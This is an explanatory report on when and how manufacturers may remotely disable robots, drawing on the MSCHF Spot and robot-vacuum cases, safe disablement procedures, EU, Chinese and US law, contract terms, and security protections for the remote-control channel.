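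A disabling update replaces the robot's software. If the battery dies during installation, the robot may not start again, and one mistake in the update can put a whole fleet out of use. Withdrawing the cloud service also affects owners who have done nothing wrong. This happened to families with the children's companion robot Moxie when its maker, Embodied, closed.

Some robots give the manufacturer less control. The current version of the control app from EngineAI, a Chinese humanoid maker, has no user accounts, cloud service or remote control over the internet. The company therefore can't suspend an account or withdraw a cloud service, but its engineers also can't use the app to help a customer remotely.

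### What happened to the art group's Spot

The best-known dispute over remote disablement involves a Spot robot that MSCHF, a Brooklyn art collective, bought for $75,000. The group mounted a paintball gun on the robot's back and, on 24 February 2021, let people on the internet take turns driving it around a gallery and firing the gun.

Boston Dynamics was open about having a slow way to disable a Spot. Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*, published before MSCHF's event, reports that the group's programmer Matthew Rayfield inferred from Boston Dynamics' documents that the company could somehow shut Spot down. Michael Perry, a vice-president at Boston Dynamics, denied that it could reach into the robot and "flip a switch", but said it could revoke the licence of a robot that someone was using illegally or harmfully. He said the robot could then no longer connect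 to the company's server for periodic firmware updates, and it "won't be active anymore". In 2020, Perry had also said that a machine would eventually deactivate if the company did not renew its licence, NDTV reported.

It is much less clear whether Boston Dynamics used one on MSCHF's robot. Perrotin, a gallery that presents the incident as part of MSCHF's work, says that Boston Dynamics remotely disabled the robot through "an undisclosed backdoor". Animal New York, in its report on a later exhibition, attributes this claim to MSCHF. Neither account includes a log, an error message or the date the robot stopped.

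Other accounts leave the cause unclear. The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog* says the event ended with Spot "failing to function correctly". In *Spot's Rampage*, a short page about the project, Rayfield recalls that the robot "didn't make it very long" but doesn't mention remote disablement. The robot may simply have broken. It fell over after about ten minutes in a journalist's trial before the event, according to a report carried by TechYes. Perrotin describes the public gradually destroying both the gallery space and the robot.

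Remote disablement was therefore suspected, but nobody has shown that it happened. The event lasted only a few hours, so if the robot failed during it, a licence that ran out gradually would be an unlikely cause unless it expired that day. A timestamped log showing a revoked licence or an incoming command would settle the question.

Boston Dynamics' current terms are more explicit than Perry was. Under the December 2025 version of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), a buyer who uses Spot as a weapon immediately loses the software licence, and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality". The terms do not specify how.

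### The vacuum cleaner that worked only at the service centre

The evidence is stronger in the case of a robot vacuum cleaner, reported in 2025. An engineer named Harishankar blocked his A11 vacuum from sending data to the manufacturer's telemetry servers, and it stopped working. Tom's Hardware reports that technicians at the service centre reset the firmware and connected the vacuum to an open network, where it ran normally. It failed again back on his home network, where the servers were still blocked. Harishankar eventually got it running offline with custom hardware and his own Python scripts.

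The vacuum failed on the network with the block and ran on the one without it, so the block was almost certainly involved in the failure. Harishankar concluded that "someone—or something" had remotely issued a kill command. He left open whether the command was a deliberate punishment or an automatic response.

Alternatively, nobody may have sent a command. The vacuum's own software might shut it down whenever it fails to reach the telemetry servers, which would produce the same pattern. To test this, someone could reset the vacuum and then disconnect it from the internet completely. No remote command could reach it, so if it still stopped, the cause would have to be in its own software.

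The owner's working vacuum became useless at home after he stopped it from sending data. The technicians apparently repaired it without discovering why it had stopped. A message on the vacuum or in its app, such as "Disabled: no contact with server", would have made the repair trip unnecessary.

### No confirmed case with a humanoid

English-language sources contain no known confirmed case of a manufacturer remotely disabling a customer's humanoid. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids and a dispute with one of them might appear only in Chinese-language news. A customer might also mistake a disabled robot for a broken one, as the vacuum's technicians seem to have done.

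Unitree sells the G1 AIR with some movements already disabled, so this is not a case of a manufacturer disabling a unit remotely. The security flaws that researchers have found in Unitree's humanoids are not such a case either, because they could let an outsider, rather than the manufacturer, take control of a robot.

The pre-order terms for 1X's home humanoid NEO don't mention disabling the robot, and 1X presents the binding terms of sale only when the customer completes the purchase. Someone who pays the deposit therefore doesn't yet know whether 1X reserves the right to disable it. Under Embodied's *Moxie Rental Program Agreement Terms and Conditions*, a customer whose card fails has five days to provide a valid one before the company remotely disables the companion robot. The agreement doesn't show whether Embodied ever did this.

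### A procedure, and how each step can fail

A support desk that regularly disables robots needs a fixed sequence of steps, because mistakes are easy to make and some can hurt people.

| Step | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the reason | The alarm is false, or the serial number is wrong | A healthy robot stops while the faulty one keeps working |
| 2. Check posture and surroundings | The camera image is old or doesn't show the stairs | The console shows the robot seated, but a carer sees it standing |
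| 3. Warn the people present | Only the account holder gets the message | Someone tries to lift the robot or restart it |
| 4. Reach a safe state | A joint has failed, or there is no room to sit | The leg motors are still working after the time allowed for sitting |
| 5. Apply the narrowest measure | The engineer disables everything | The robot can't charge, speak or report its location |
| 6. Confirm that it took effect | The command never arrived | The robot still responds to a small test command |
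| 7. Preserve the logs | A reset or an update erases them | The record begins after the fault |
| 8. Name who can lift the measure | Nobody has the authority, or too many people do | A repaired robot sits unused, or a faulty one returns to work |
| 9. Test before return to service | The test differs from the robot's real work | The fault returns on the first day |

Checking the reason can be as simple as asking someone on site to read the number on the robot's back. Before applying a measure to many robots, the desk should first try it on one that is already docked, so that a mistake affects only that robot.

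Seating the robot before locking its motion matters most with two-legged robots, because one locked while standing stays on its feet for hours or days. *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*, the dealer Legit's safety instructions for Unitree humanoids, recommends securing a robot that has to stand for a long time, for example in a protective frame. If the robot can't sit, somebody has to bring a frame or support it before the lock is applied.

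The most limited form of remote shutdown should nearly always leave charging on, except when the battery is swelling. The *Terms and Conditions* of RobotLAB, an American dealer, pass on manufacturers' advice to charge idle batteries at least once every three months. If a lock also blocked charging, a robot locked for half a year during a contract dispute might come back with a ruined battery.

Sending a disable command does not prove that the robot is out of use. If 3 percent of a fleet of 500 is offline, 15 robots will miss the command and can keep walking. The console should list them as "not yet disabled", and someone at each site should stop them by hand. For the other 485, the operator can send a harmless command, such as turning the head a few degrees, and see whether the robot rejects it. This is a better check than a delivery receipt.

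The engineer should copy the logs before an update or a full shutdown, which may be earlier than the table shows, unless waiting would put someone in danger. Repairs can also destroy evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, the firmware reset at the vacuum's service centre removed the code that had stopped the vacuum. Embodied warned Moxie customers that it would erase the robot's storage during hardware repairs and left them to make their own backups. The manufacturer may have no other copy. Boston Dynamics, for example, receives a Spot's service logs only if the customer has authorised regular transfers or sends them with a request for help.

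Someone must also be able to put a disabled robot back in service. EngineAI sensibly forbids customers to resume use until they have fully fixed all faults, but it does not specify who decides that a fault is fixed. The record of each disablement should name one person and a deputy who can reverse it, and set a date for them to review it, so that a robot does not stay locked because the engineer who locked it has changed jobs.

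The final test has to resemble the robot's real work. The vacuum passed its test at the service centre but failed at home because the networks were different. A humanoid that carries trays in a carpeted corridor should pass a test on that carpet, on that building's network and with a loaded tray.

Testing can also be dangerous. According to the incident summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), a Unitree H1 thrashed uncontrollably while hanging from a crane in a laboratory. The crane collapsed, and the robot narrowly missed nearby technicians. A crane or frame keeps a robot from falling but doesn't stop its arms and legs from swinging. Hanging the robot may even cause the swinging if the balance software keeps searching for the floor. The first test should therefore use low speed and torque limits, with everyone out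 of reach and one person holding the emergency stop. The robot can then stand, walk in an empty room and finally carry a load.

### Three robots at the top of a staircase

If someone disables a 65 kg humanoid at the top of a staircase, it could fall down the stairs. A fall on a level floor would release about 574 joules. Falling down a flight with a drop of 2.7 metres would release another 65 × 9.81 × 2.7, or about 1,700 joules. The total would be about four times the energy of the level fall, spread over several impacts, and the robot could hit anyone coming up the stairs.

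The procedure is the same whatever the reason for disabling the robot, but the time available and the right method are very different:

| | Swelling battery | Suspected intrusion | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes at most | Minutes if the robot behaves normally, seconds if it doesn't | Days or weeks |
| Who acts first | Whoever is nearby | A carer on site, by phone with the support desk | The billing department, in writing |
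| At the staircase | Clear the area, then move the robot back and seat it if that is quick | Clear the stairs, then seat the robot using local controls | Leave it alone |
| Measure | Motors off, no charging, no restart | Outside connections cut, then a motion lock | No new jobs once it is docked |
| Logs | Use what the robot has already sent | Copy them before any reset | Keep the payment records and notices |
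| Who can lift it | The technician who replaces the battery | A security engineer, with the deployer's agreement | The billing department |
| Test before return | Charge and run the new battery under supervision | Check the reinstalled software and the new passwords, then walk the robot | A short walk if it has been idle for long |

A damaged or ageing battery cell can swell with gas and may then catch fire. The robot's sensors may miss the swelling at first, so the warning could come from a carer who notices a bulging cover. Disabling the robot stops it from charging or drawing heavy current, which would make things worse, but no software measure will stop the reaction inside the cell.

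The staircase is also an escape route. If the robot can back more than its own height away from the top step and sit down within a few seconds, it should do so, ideally where people don't need to pass. It should not walk down a corridor full of residents to reach its usual dock. If there is smoke or hissing, everyone should leave the robot where it is and call the fire service.

Nobody should try to finish the shutdown by hand. According to AgiBot, a person switches off its X2 by holding a button on the battery for about five seconds, which would mean pressing on the swollen pack. The support desk can switch off the motors remotely and leave the battery monitor running, since the monitor needs little power and its temperature readings would help the fire service.

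When the desk suspects an intrusion, it can't fully trust what the console shows, because an intruder who can send commands to the robot may also be able to replace its camera image with an old one. The engineer should therefore phone someone who can see the robot and ask what it is doing.

If the robot is standing quietly, the carer should clear people from the stairs above and below before anyone cuts the connection. Cutting it first might alert the intruder while people are still in the robot's path. It would also trigger the robot's response to a lost connection, and a robot that tries to sit on the edge of the top step may fall. The carer can use the handheld controller to move the robot back and seat it, while staying well out of reach in case the intruder controls the handheld too. If the robot moves towards someone and the stairs are clear, the carer should press the emergency stop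 at once, even if the robot falls down them.

Switching off the Wi-Fi may not contain the problem. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw that could let an infected robot infect other Unitree robots over Bluetooth. Staff should move other robots out of range or switch them off. If the suspect robot is behaving normally, they should leave it on once it is seated, because some traces of an intrusion are held only in working memory and are lost when the power goes off.

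A missed payment doesn't make a robot more dangerous, so it doesn't justify shutting the robot down while it is on the stairs. Existing contracts already give customers time to pay. Embodied gave Moxie customers five days to replace a failed payment card. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023, December 2025 version) puts a customer in default after thirty days without payment, and then requires the company to give ten days' written notice before it cancels the lease. The lease lists cancellation and repossession among the company's remedies, but doesn't mention remote disablement. RobotLAB warns that late payment may lead to suspension of the service.

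The greatest danger is an automatic motion lock, such as one a billing system sends at midnight on the due date with no information about where the robot is standing. The billing system should only be able to request a restriction, which the robot applies after finishing its job and returning to its dock. Blocking new jobs is enough to protect the company's money. The robot should still be able to charge, send fault alerts and receive safety updates.

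The notice has to reach both the person who pays and the people who will need a replacement for the robot. Foley & Lardner point out that work piles up in a warehouse when a humanoid stops feeding a production line. In a care home, the manager needs time to find someone to carry the supper trays. The system can lift the block automatically when the payment arrives, but a robot that has been idle for a month should do a test walk in an empty room before it goes near stairs again.

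## Who may stop or disable a robot: law and contract

A law that requires manufacturers to build in a remote stop doesn't necessarily give anyone the right to use it. In the invented care home, an engineer disabled the robot's walking because its knee was failing, and nobody objected. If the engineer had done it over an unpaid bill, or if the manager had wanted the robot walking again before the repair, the outcome would have depended on the contract, the country and whether the customer was a business or a consumer.

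### The remote supervisor in EU law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the EU Machinery Regulation, is the closest thing to a law on looking after robots remotely. It applies from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person elsewhere receive information and alerts and give a few commands.

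The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine may accept these commands only while the supervisor can see its movements and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, current or impending, that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

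Under these rules, an engineer could tell the care home's robot to sit down while watching a live camera picture, but not with only a temperature graph. Read literally, the condition would also block a remote stop after the camera failed, or a stop of forty robots at once unless someone could see all of them. This is odd because losing the picture is a good reason to stop a robot. The regulation partly compensates by requiring the robot's own control system to perform the safety functions, even when a supervisor is giving orders.

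The rule about an inactive supervisory function could be expensive for deployers. The regulation doesn't specify whether a lost connection makes the function inactive, but a cautious manufacturer would assume it does, and a Wi-Fi failure would then halt every robot in the building. Losing power or the connection also must not create a hazard or cause any moving part or load to fall. A two-legged robot can't fully meet that requirement, but in such cases the regulation accepts a design that comes as close as current technology allows.

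The supervisor's permitted orders do not include disabling the robot. This limit applies only to the supervisory function, so a manufacturer could still disable a robot by another route, such as a software update. The robot would have to keep evidence of the change, because the regulation requires machines to record interventions in their software, whether legitimate or not, and to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions available for five years after each upload. The five-year log exists only to prove compliance to the authorities, so this rule gives an owner who suspects a remote lock no right to read it.

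All of these duties concern the design of the machine. They don't require a care home to have a supervisor on shift or entitle a manufacturer to stop a robot it has sold.

### Does a humanoid count?

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work in its area without an operator's constant involvement. A humanoid moving totes around a warehouse by itself seems to fit. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains the term simply as "robots". Machinery must also have a specific application, but a machine still qualifies if it lacks only the software for its manufacturer's intended application, so this requirement may not exclude a general-purpose humanoid.

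If Tau Robotics brought its cleaning robots to Europe, they would come under different rules because people steer them. A remote-controlled machine must stop "automatically and immediately" if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal (in effect a heartbeat) arrives within a set time. An immediate stop is difficult for a robot that needs several seconds to sit down. NEO would probably have to satisfy both sets of rules, since it does some chores by itself and others under the control of a 1X employee.

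NEO might also be entirely exempt from the regulation. The regulation exempts household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home humanoid with a wireless connection is radio equipment. It is debatable whether a robot that folds laundry is a household appliance. If it is, the EU's general rules on consumer product safety would apply, and they don't require a supervisory function.

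Machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories are exempt too, as is specific equipment for amusement parks. Many humanoids now go to research and entertainment, but a standard model bought by a university or theme park probably doesn't qualify, because its manufacturer didn't design it specially for that use.

Machines that reach the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 directive rather than the new regulation, according to Baker McKenzie, so two identical humanoids could be subject to different laws depending on when each reached the market. The new regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

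### The deployer's duties that dropped out

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to add further duties. Article 14 requires that people be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight of the system to people with the right training and authority, to suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous, and to inform workers before using it in the workplace.

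In July 2026, the European Union changed the law so that most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine or is itself a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than eliminate them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

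That description is fair for the stop button, because Article 14 is among the provisions the Commission has to carry over. The others cover matters such as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 26 is not among them, so the AI Act will not require a warehouse to put a trained person with authority in charge of a humanoid that is high-risk only because it is a machine. Ordinary workplace safety law may still require this, and the Machinery Regulation lets EU countries make their own rules to protect workers who use machines.

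A robot can also be high-risk because of what its AI does. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes recognising emotions, so from 2 December 2027 the deployer's duties could apply after all to a companion robot that tries to read its user's mood. A manufacturer that has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before that date can keep selling the model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers a reason not to improve old designs.

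### China's guidelines and Beijing's identity numbers

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry released ethical guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots. According to Global Times, the guidelines require that robots remain under effective human supervision and authorisation at all times, and that people be able to stop them. Developers must provide ways for a person to take control and to pause, adjust or terminate the system. If a robot keeps learning after it leaves the laboratory, they must also specify when a human has to confirm its decisions.

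The guidelines, as reported, don't specify which human should be able to stop a robot. A nurse with an emergency stop, an owner with an app and an engineer at the manufacturer could each satisfy the principle, even if they disagreed about whether the robot should be running. The guidelines are also addressed to developers, so they don't settle what a manufacturer may do to a robot after selling it.

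China is also working on identifying individual robots, which anyone who disables one remotely has to get right. A platform launched in Beijing in June 2026 is meant to follow each humanoid from development through sale and maintenance to recycling. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), every robot will eventually have a 29-character number: two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual unit. (China's proposed ethics standard would also require a tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).)

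With such a number, a support desk could make sure it was locking the right robot, and a buyer could check whether a second-hand robot was stolen or under recall. The number would not show who has the authority to lock the robot unless the register also recorded the current owner, any lender with a claim on the robot, and any disablement still in force. The Beijing announcement mentions none of these. It does describe the platform as a tool for more precise government regulation, so the authorities might one day use it to tell a manufacturer which robots to take out of service.

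### When the manufacturer has to act

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its robot breaks the rules must immediately correct the problem, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the robot endangers people, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities at once.

The regulation defines a recall as a measure aimed at getting the product back from the user, so locking a robot over the network is not a recall, though it could be a sensible first step. If a manufacturer found that 500 robots had the same faulty bearing as the care home's robot, it could disable walking that afternoon and send technicians over the following weeks. The regulation neither requires nor forbids the lock, but the manufacturer couldn't stop there, because its customers would still have faulty machines.

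Telemetry makes this duty start earlier. A manufacturer that receives a record of every fall will find it hard to argue, after fifty falls, that it had no reason to suspect a problem. The same is true of home robots in the United States, where a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. In the EU, manufacturers of consumer products must report without undue delay any accident that causes death or serious harm to someone's health. The AI Act's reporting rule, which the Commission must reflect in the machinery rules by August 2028, generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 days to report a death.

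The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Under the directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, a connected service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a manufacturer of connected humanoids could remain liable for their software for years.

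If an engineer sends a motion lock that makes a standing robot collapse onto a resident, the resident could claim compensation from the manufacturer under the directive. The resident would have to prove the defect, the injury and that the defect caused the injury, but not negligence. No clause in the care home's contract could remove that right. The home couldn't use the directive to recover the price of the robot or the cost of extra staff, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself.

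The law is less clear when the manufacturer knew about a dangerous fault and didn't disable the robot. The directive mentions failure to provide safety updates but not failure to shut a robot down. A court could reasonably treat a lock as a kind of safety update, particularly if the manufacturer had sent one to other customers' robots.

| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that reach the market after this date |
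| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including the supervisory function |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recognising emotions |
| 2 August 2028 | AI safety requirements within the Machinery Regulation, at the latest |

### What manufacturers' terms allow

Safety is not the only reason a manufacturer might want to disable a robot. The terms that companies publish differ in how much they allow:

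| Contract | Who owns the robot | What can end the customer's use | After a missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics, sale of Spot | The customer, apart from the software | Use as a weapon or to intimidate, illegal or very hazardous use, unstructured home use, non-academic use by a buyer with an academic discount | Interest, and no further shipments |
| Boston Dynamics, lease of Spot | Boston Dynamics | Any default, including credible signs that the customer intends to break a material term | Default after 30 days, then possible cancellation or repossession |

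Boston Dynamics' sale terms for Spot allow it to disable a robot immediately if the buyer breaks the conditions of an academic discount. It could do so if a university used its discounted Spot for a paid inspection job, even though this would endanger nobody. The clause has no notice period and no procedure for a customer who disputes the facts. Late payment is not among the listed reasons for disabling a robot, but the buyer owes interest of up to 1.5 percent a month.

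The ban on intimidation could also cover uses that don't involve weapons. In 2020, NDTV carried a report that Boston Dynamics had refused a customer who wanted Spot for a haunted house, because it would show the robot in a negative light. A haunted house is meant to scare visitors, so under the present terms a buyer who used Spot in one might lose the robot's functions.

A buyer can even lose a Spot without doing anything wrong. If someone claims that the robot infringes a patent, Boston Dynamics may require the customer to return or dispose of it in exchange for its depreciated value. (The company may also replace it, modify it or obtain permission for its continued use.)

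The lease is confusing about its ten-day notice period, because one of the remedies that should follow that period is repossessing the robot "without notice to Customer". The lease also lets Boston Dynamics use any other remedy the law provides, and American law provides one that the lease doesn't name.

Other contracts tie the robot to a place or a period. The licence in Bear Robotics' *Customer Agreement Terms & Conditions* lasts for the subscription term and covers use only at the authorised site, so a business that moved a robot to another branch without permission would be outside its licence. According to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, NEO's monthly subscription requires a six-month commitment, about $3,000 in total, after which the customer can extend it or return the robot. 1X customers can get their deposit back for 14 days after the company invites them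 to order, which gives them time to ask for the terms of sale and check them for a suspension clause.

If a company disables a robot by mistake, the customer may recover very little. Boston Dynamics' terms generally exclude indirect losses, and its lease also caps most claims at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A warehouse could still owe its own customers for late deliveries. Foley & Lardner point out that contracts written for a human workforce probably don't cover a robot that stops a whole line. The deployer should negotiate compensation for wrongful disablement before the robot arrives.

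### Lenders, lessors and consumers

The remedy that the Spot lease doesn't name comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted in some form. Section 9-609 lets a lender whose loan is secured on goods take them away after the borrower defaults or, if they are business equipment, disable them where they are. Section 2A-525 gives a company that leases out goods a similar right if the customer uses them in a trade or business. Neither the lender nor the leasing company needs a court order if it acts without a "breach of the peace", which usually means without force, threats or a confrontation.

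The code's official comment illustrates the rule with heavy equipment that would be expensive to remove. Locking a robot remotely is much easier than disabling a printing press, because nobody has to enter the building. But according to the comment, the right to disable equipment doesn't justify unreasonable action. Locking a docked robot on a Sunday would probably be reasonable, but making one collapse on a staircase would not.

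The right also depends on what the customer failed to pay. If a warehouse borrows $200,000 to buy a Digit and stops repaying the loan, the lender may have the robot disabled. If the warehouse has paid for the robot and misses only the $36,000 annual fee for software and maintenance, Section 9-609 doesn't let Agility disable it unless the robot is also security for that fee. Agility could stop providing the software if its contract allowed that, which might have the same effect on the warehouse.

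The code gives a lender no right to disable a robot bought for the home, because its definition of equipment excludes consumer goods and Section 2A-525 applies only to business use. The lender could still repossess a NEO peacefully. A contract might also include a clause letting the lender lock it, and state consumer law would decide whether that clause was valid.

European consumers have broader protection. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a standard clause doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds, or change a product's characteristics without a valid reason.

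Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the same kind of test to a remote lock in October 2022. Customers had bought electric cars but rented the batteries, and the rental terms let the company block recharging after it ended the contract. The court held the clause invalid. Normally a company that wants its property back has to go to court, but the block forced the customer to sue instead, and it made the customer's own car useless as well as the battery.

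The case is a good guide to a home robot that runs on a subscription. If a householder has paid $20,000 for the body and the manufacturer locks the whole robot over a $20 monthly app subscription, the imbalance looks even greater than with the car. A household that rents the entire robot has a weaker argument, because it does not own what the manufacturer locks. The court's point about who should have to sue would still apply, and a person who relies on the robot to fetch things would have more to lose than a driver who can take a bus.

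A care home can't use the directive on unfair terms, because it signs as a business. Its residents are consumers in their own dealings, but they are not parties to the contract for the robot. The residents, who have the most to lose from a commercial lock, may therefore have the least legal protection against it.

### Staff who stop a rented robot

An employee who sees a rented humanoid walking towards a colleague may stop it, whoever owns it. According to Foley & Lardner, US employers must provide a workplace free from serious, recognised hazards, and renting the robot doesn't transfer that duty to the rental company. EU law protects the employee more directly. Employers must let workers take appropriate steps when the danger is serious and imminent and no superior is available, and may not penalise them unless they were careless.

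The Spot lease allows only authorised people with adequate training to use the robot. That makes sense for driving it, but a deployer shouldn't treat it as a reason to prevent cleaners and visitors from using the emergency stop. If a supplier wants to charge for unnecessary stops, the contract should exempt any stop made in good faith. An employee worried about the charge may hesitate for a second, which is long enough for the robot to walk a metre.

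Staff also need to know that the robot will stay stopped. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must hold until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. The contract should also bar the support desk from restarting the robot until someone on site agrees.

The right to stop a robot doesn't include the right to repair or alter it. Under the Spot lease, only Boston Dynamics and companies it has authorised may repair the robot. An employer that no longer trusts its robot can leave it in the dock, but normally has to keep paying rent. If the robot has a defect that Boston Dynamics can't fix within 30 days, either side may end the lease.

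### Refusing a disablement, or undoing it

An owner who doesn't want a manufacturer to disable a robot can disconnect it from the internet. This is usually lawful, but it also cuts off safety updates, and a robot with an expiring licence will still stop when the licence expires. If a fault that an update would have fixed then injures the owner, a court applying the new EU liability rules could reduce the compensation.

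Undoing a lock that is already in place is riskier. Boston Dynamics' customers agree not to reverse-engineer Spot, and the usual limit on their liability to the company doesn't apply if they do. US copyright law also restricts bypassing software locks. An exemption for repairing devices designed mainly for consumers might cover NEO but not a warehouse robot. Even for NEO, it is doubtful that removing a lock the manufacturer applied on purpose counts as a repair.

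In the EU, a business that changes a robot's software may legally become its manufacturer if the original manufacturer didn't plan for the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Removing a humanoid's speed limit could qualify, because a faster robot may need extra measures to keep it stable. The business would then have to show that the modified robot meets the safety requirements. Removing a lock imposed because of an unpaid invoice should not have that effect, since the robot would be no more dangerous than before.

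### Who should have the final say

The best argument for letting manufacturers disable robots remotely is that only the manufacturer can see the whole fleet. If the knee joints overheat in 40 of 500 robots, the manufacturer has evidence of a bad batch and can act on the other 460 before anyone is hurt. A care home with one of those robots would see only a maintenance problem. Emailing a warning to owners may not be enough, because they might ignore it. The owner's property rights are a poor reason to keep a robot walking when it may be faulty, because the people it could fall on haven't agreed to take that risk.

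This argument justifies only a limited power. If a robot has a faulty knee, disabling its walking is enough, and the lock should end when a qualified technician has fixed the fault. It would also be reasonable to let an independent technician certify the repair, so that a manufacturer can't use a safety lock to sell its own spare parts.

Theft is another reason to keep a remote lock. A stolen home robot may contain a map of the house, and a thief will find it harder to sell if it doesn't work. But the owner can request that lock, and the manufacturer needs to check that the request is genuine, since a former partner might report a robot stolen to take it away from the person who still lives with it.

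Misuse is more difficult because the manufacturer may have to act against its own customer. If someone mounts a gun on a robot, someone could die while the manufacturer waits for a court, and few people would object to locking the robot immediately. A lock is much harder to defend when the misuse is a professor using the robot for a consulting job. The manufacturer would be judging a dispute in which it has a financial interest, and the customer would have to contest the decision after the robot had already been disabled.

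Owners' strongest argument against remote shutdown is that they depend on the robot. A person who has arranged daily life around one, or a business that has reassigned the staff who used to do the robot's work, can't easily manage without it at short notice. That gives the manufacturer great bargaining power in any dispute, even when the customer is right. Manufacturers can reply that they need some way to get paid, and that suing over $499 a month isn't worthwhile. But instead of suddenly locking the robot, they could charge interest, refuse new features or end the subscription after proper notice.

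A manufacturer should be free to impose a narrow safety lock without asking first, as long as it gives its reason immediately and someone else can review the lock. For a commercial lock, it should have to give notice and, if the customer disputes the debt, wait for an independent decision. During that time, the owner should be able to refuse the commercial lock, but not to lift a safety lock on their own.

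### Agreeing to it in advance

Few buyers will have thought about remote disablement when they accept a robot's terms. Their consent to it would mean more if they gave it separately from the rest of the contract and from consent to cameras and data collection, which raises different problems. The clause should state why the company may disable the robot, which functions will keep working, what notice the company will give, and whom to call if it makes a mistake. It should also cover what happens if the company is sold or closes.

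The buyer can agree only on their own behalf. If a husband accepts the terms for a home robot that his disabled wife uses far more than he does, she should also get the warning and be able to dispute the lock herself. In the care home, the manager should explain to residents before the robot arrives that the manufacturer can switch off its walking, and ask what help they would want if that happens. If the robot's knee is failing, a resident can't veto the safety lock but can reasonably insist that someone else bring supper.

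## Keeping the remote channel out of the wrong hands

A contract can settle when a manufacturer may disable a robot, but it doesn't stop anyone else from sending the same command. If the manufacturer can stop every unit from one console, so can anyone who takes over that console. An intruder can do much more harm if the console also carries driving commands and camera pictures. In early 2026, a flaw gave outsiders access to the live cameras, microphones and room maps of thousands of home robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. The case appears in National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, an article on a decision by the US communications regulator.

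### What each protection prevents

Each robot should have its own cryptographic key, a secret number it uses to prove its identity to the server. If every robot of a model has the same key, someone can buy one, extract the key and use it against all the others. With separate keys, someone who extracts one robot's key can compromise only that robot. The server also has to check who is asking for a key, or an intruder can get it without touching the robot.

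Digital signatures prevent forged commands and software updates. The manufacturer signs each one with a private key that only it holds, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. Encryption alone is weaker, because a key that lets the robot read an update may also let an outsider write a false one. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a weakness in Unitree's robots. An outsider could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's updates, alter an update and have the robot accept it. The problem appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in February 2026, although nobody had yet published a way to install a false update without the owner noticing.

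Reading a robot's temperature, stopping it and driving it should require separate permissions. Otherwise, someone who steals a nurse's password for checking the battery could also drive the robot down the corridor. In the care home, the nurse's phone needs permission to take readings from the robot and stop it. Only a named remote operator should have permission to drive, limited to one robot and the length of one job.

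A command to the whole fleet should need approval from two people. This protects against a stolen account, a malicious employee and an engineer who selects "all robots" by mistake. The robots themselves should check for both signatures, because an intruder who controls the server could skip a check made there. Waiting for a second person takes time, so the manufacturer could approve one mild emergency command in advance, such as "finish the step, sit down and wait".

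Expiry times prevent an attacker from recording a genuine command and sending it again later. A "start walking" command from Tuesday should be useless on Friday, when a technician may have a hand in the robot's knee. Movement commands should expire within seconds, and each should carry a number that the robot accepts only once. Passwords and keys should expire too, so that a lost tablet or a former employee doesn't keep access for years. (A safety lock is different. The command to apply it can expire, but once the robot has accepted the lock, it should last until someone lifts it.)

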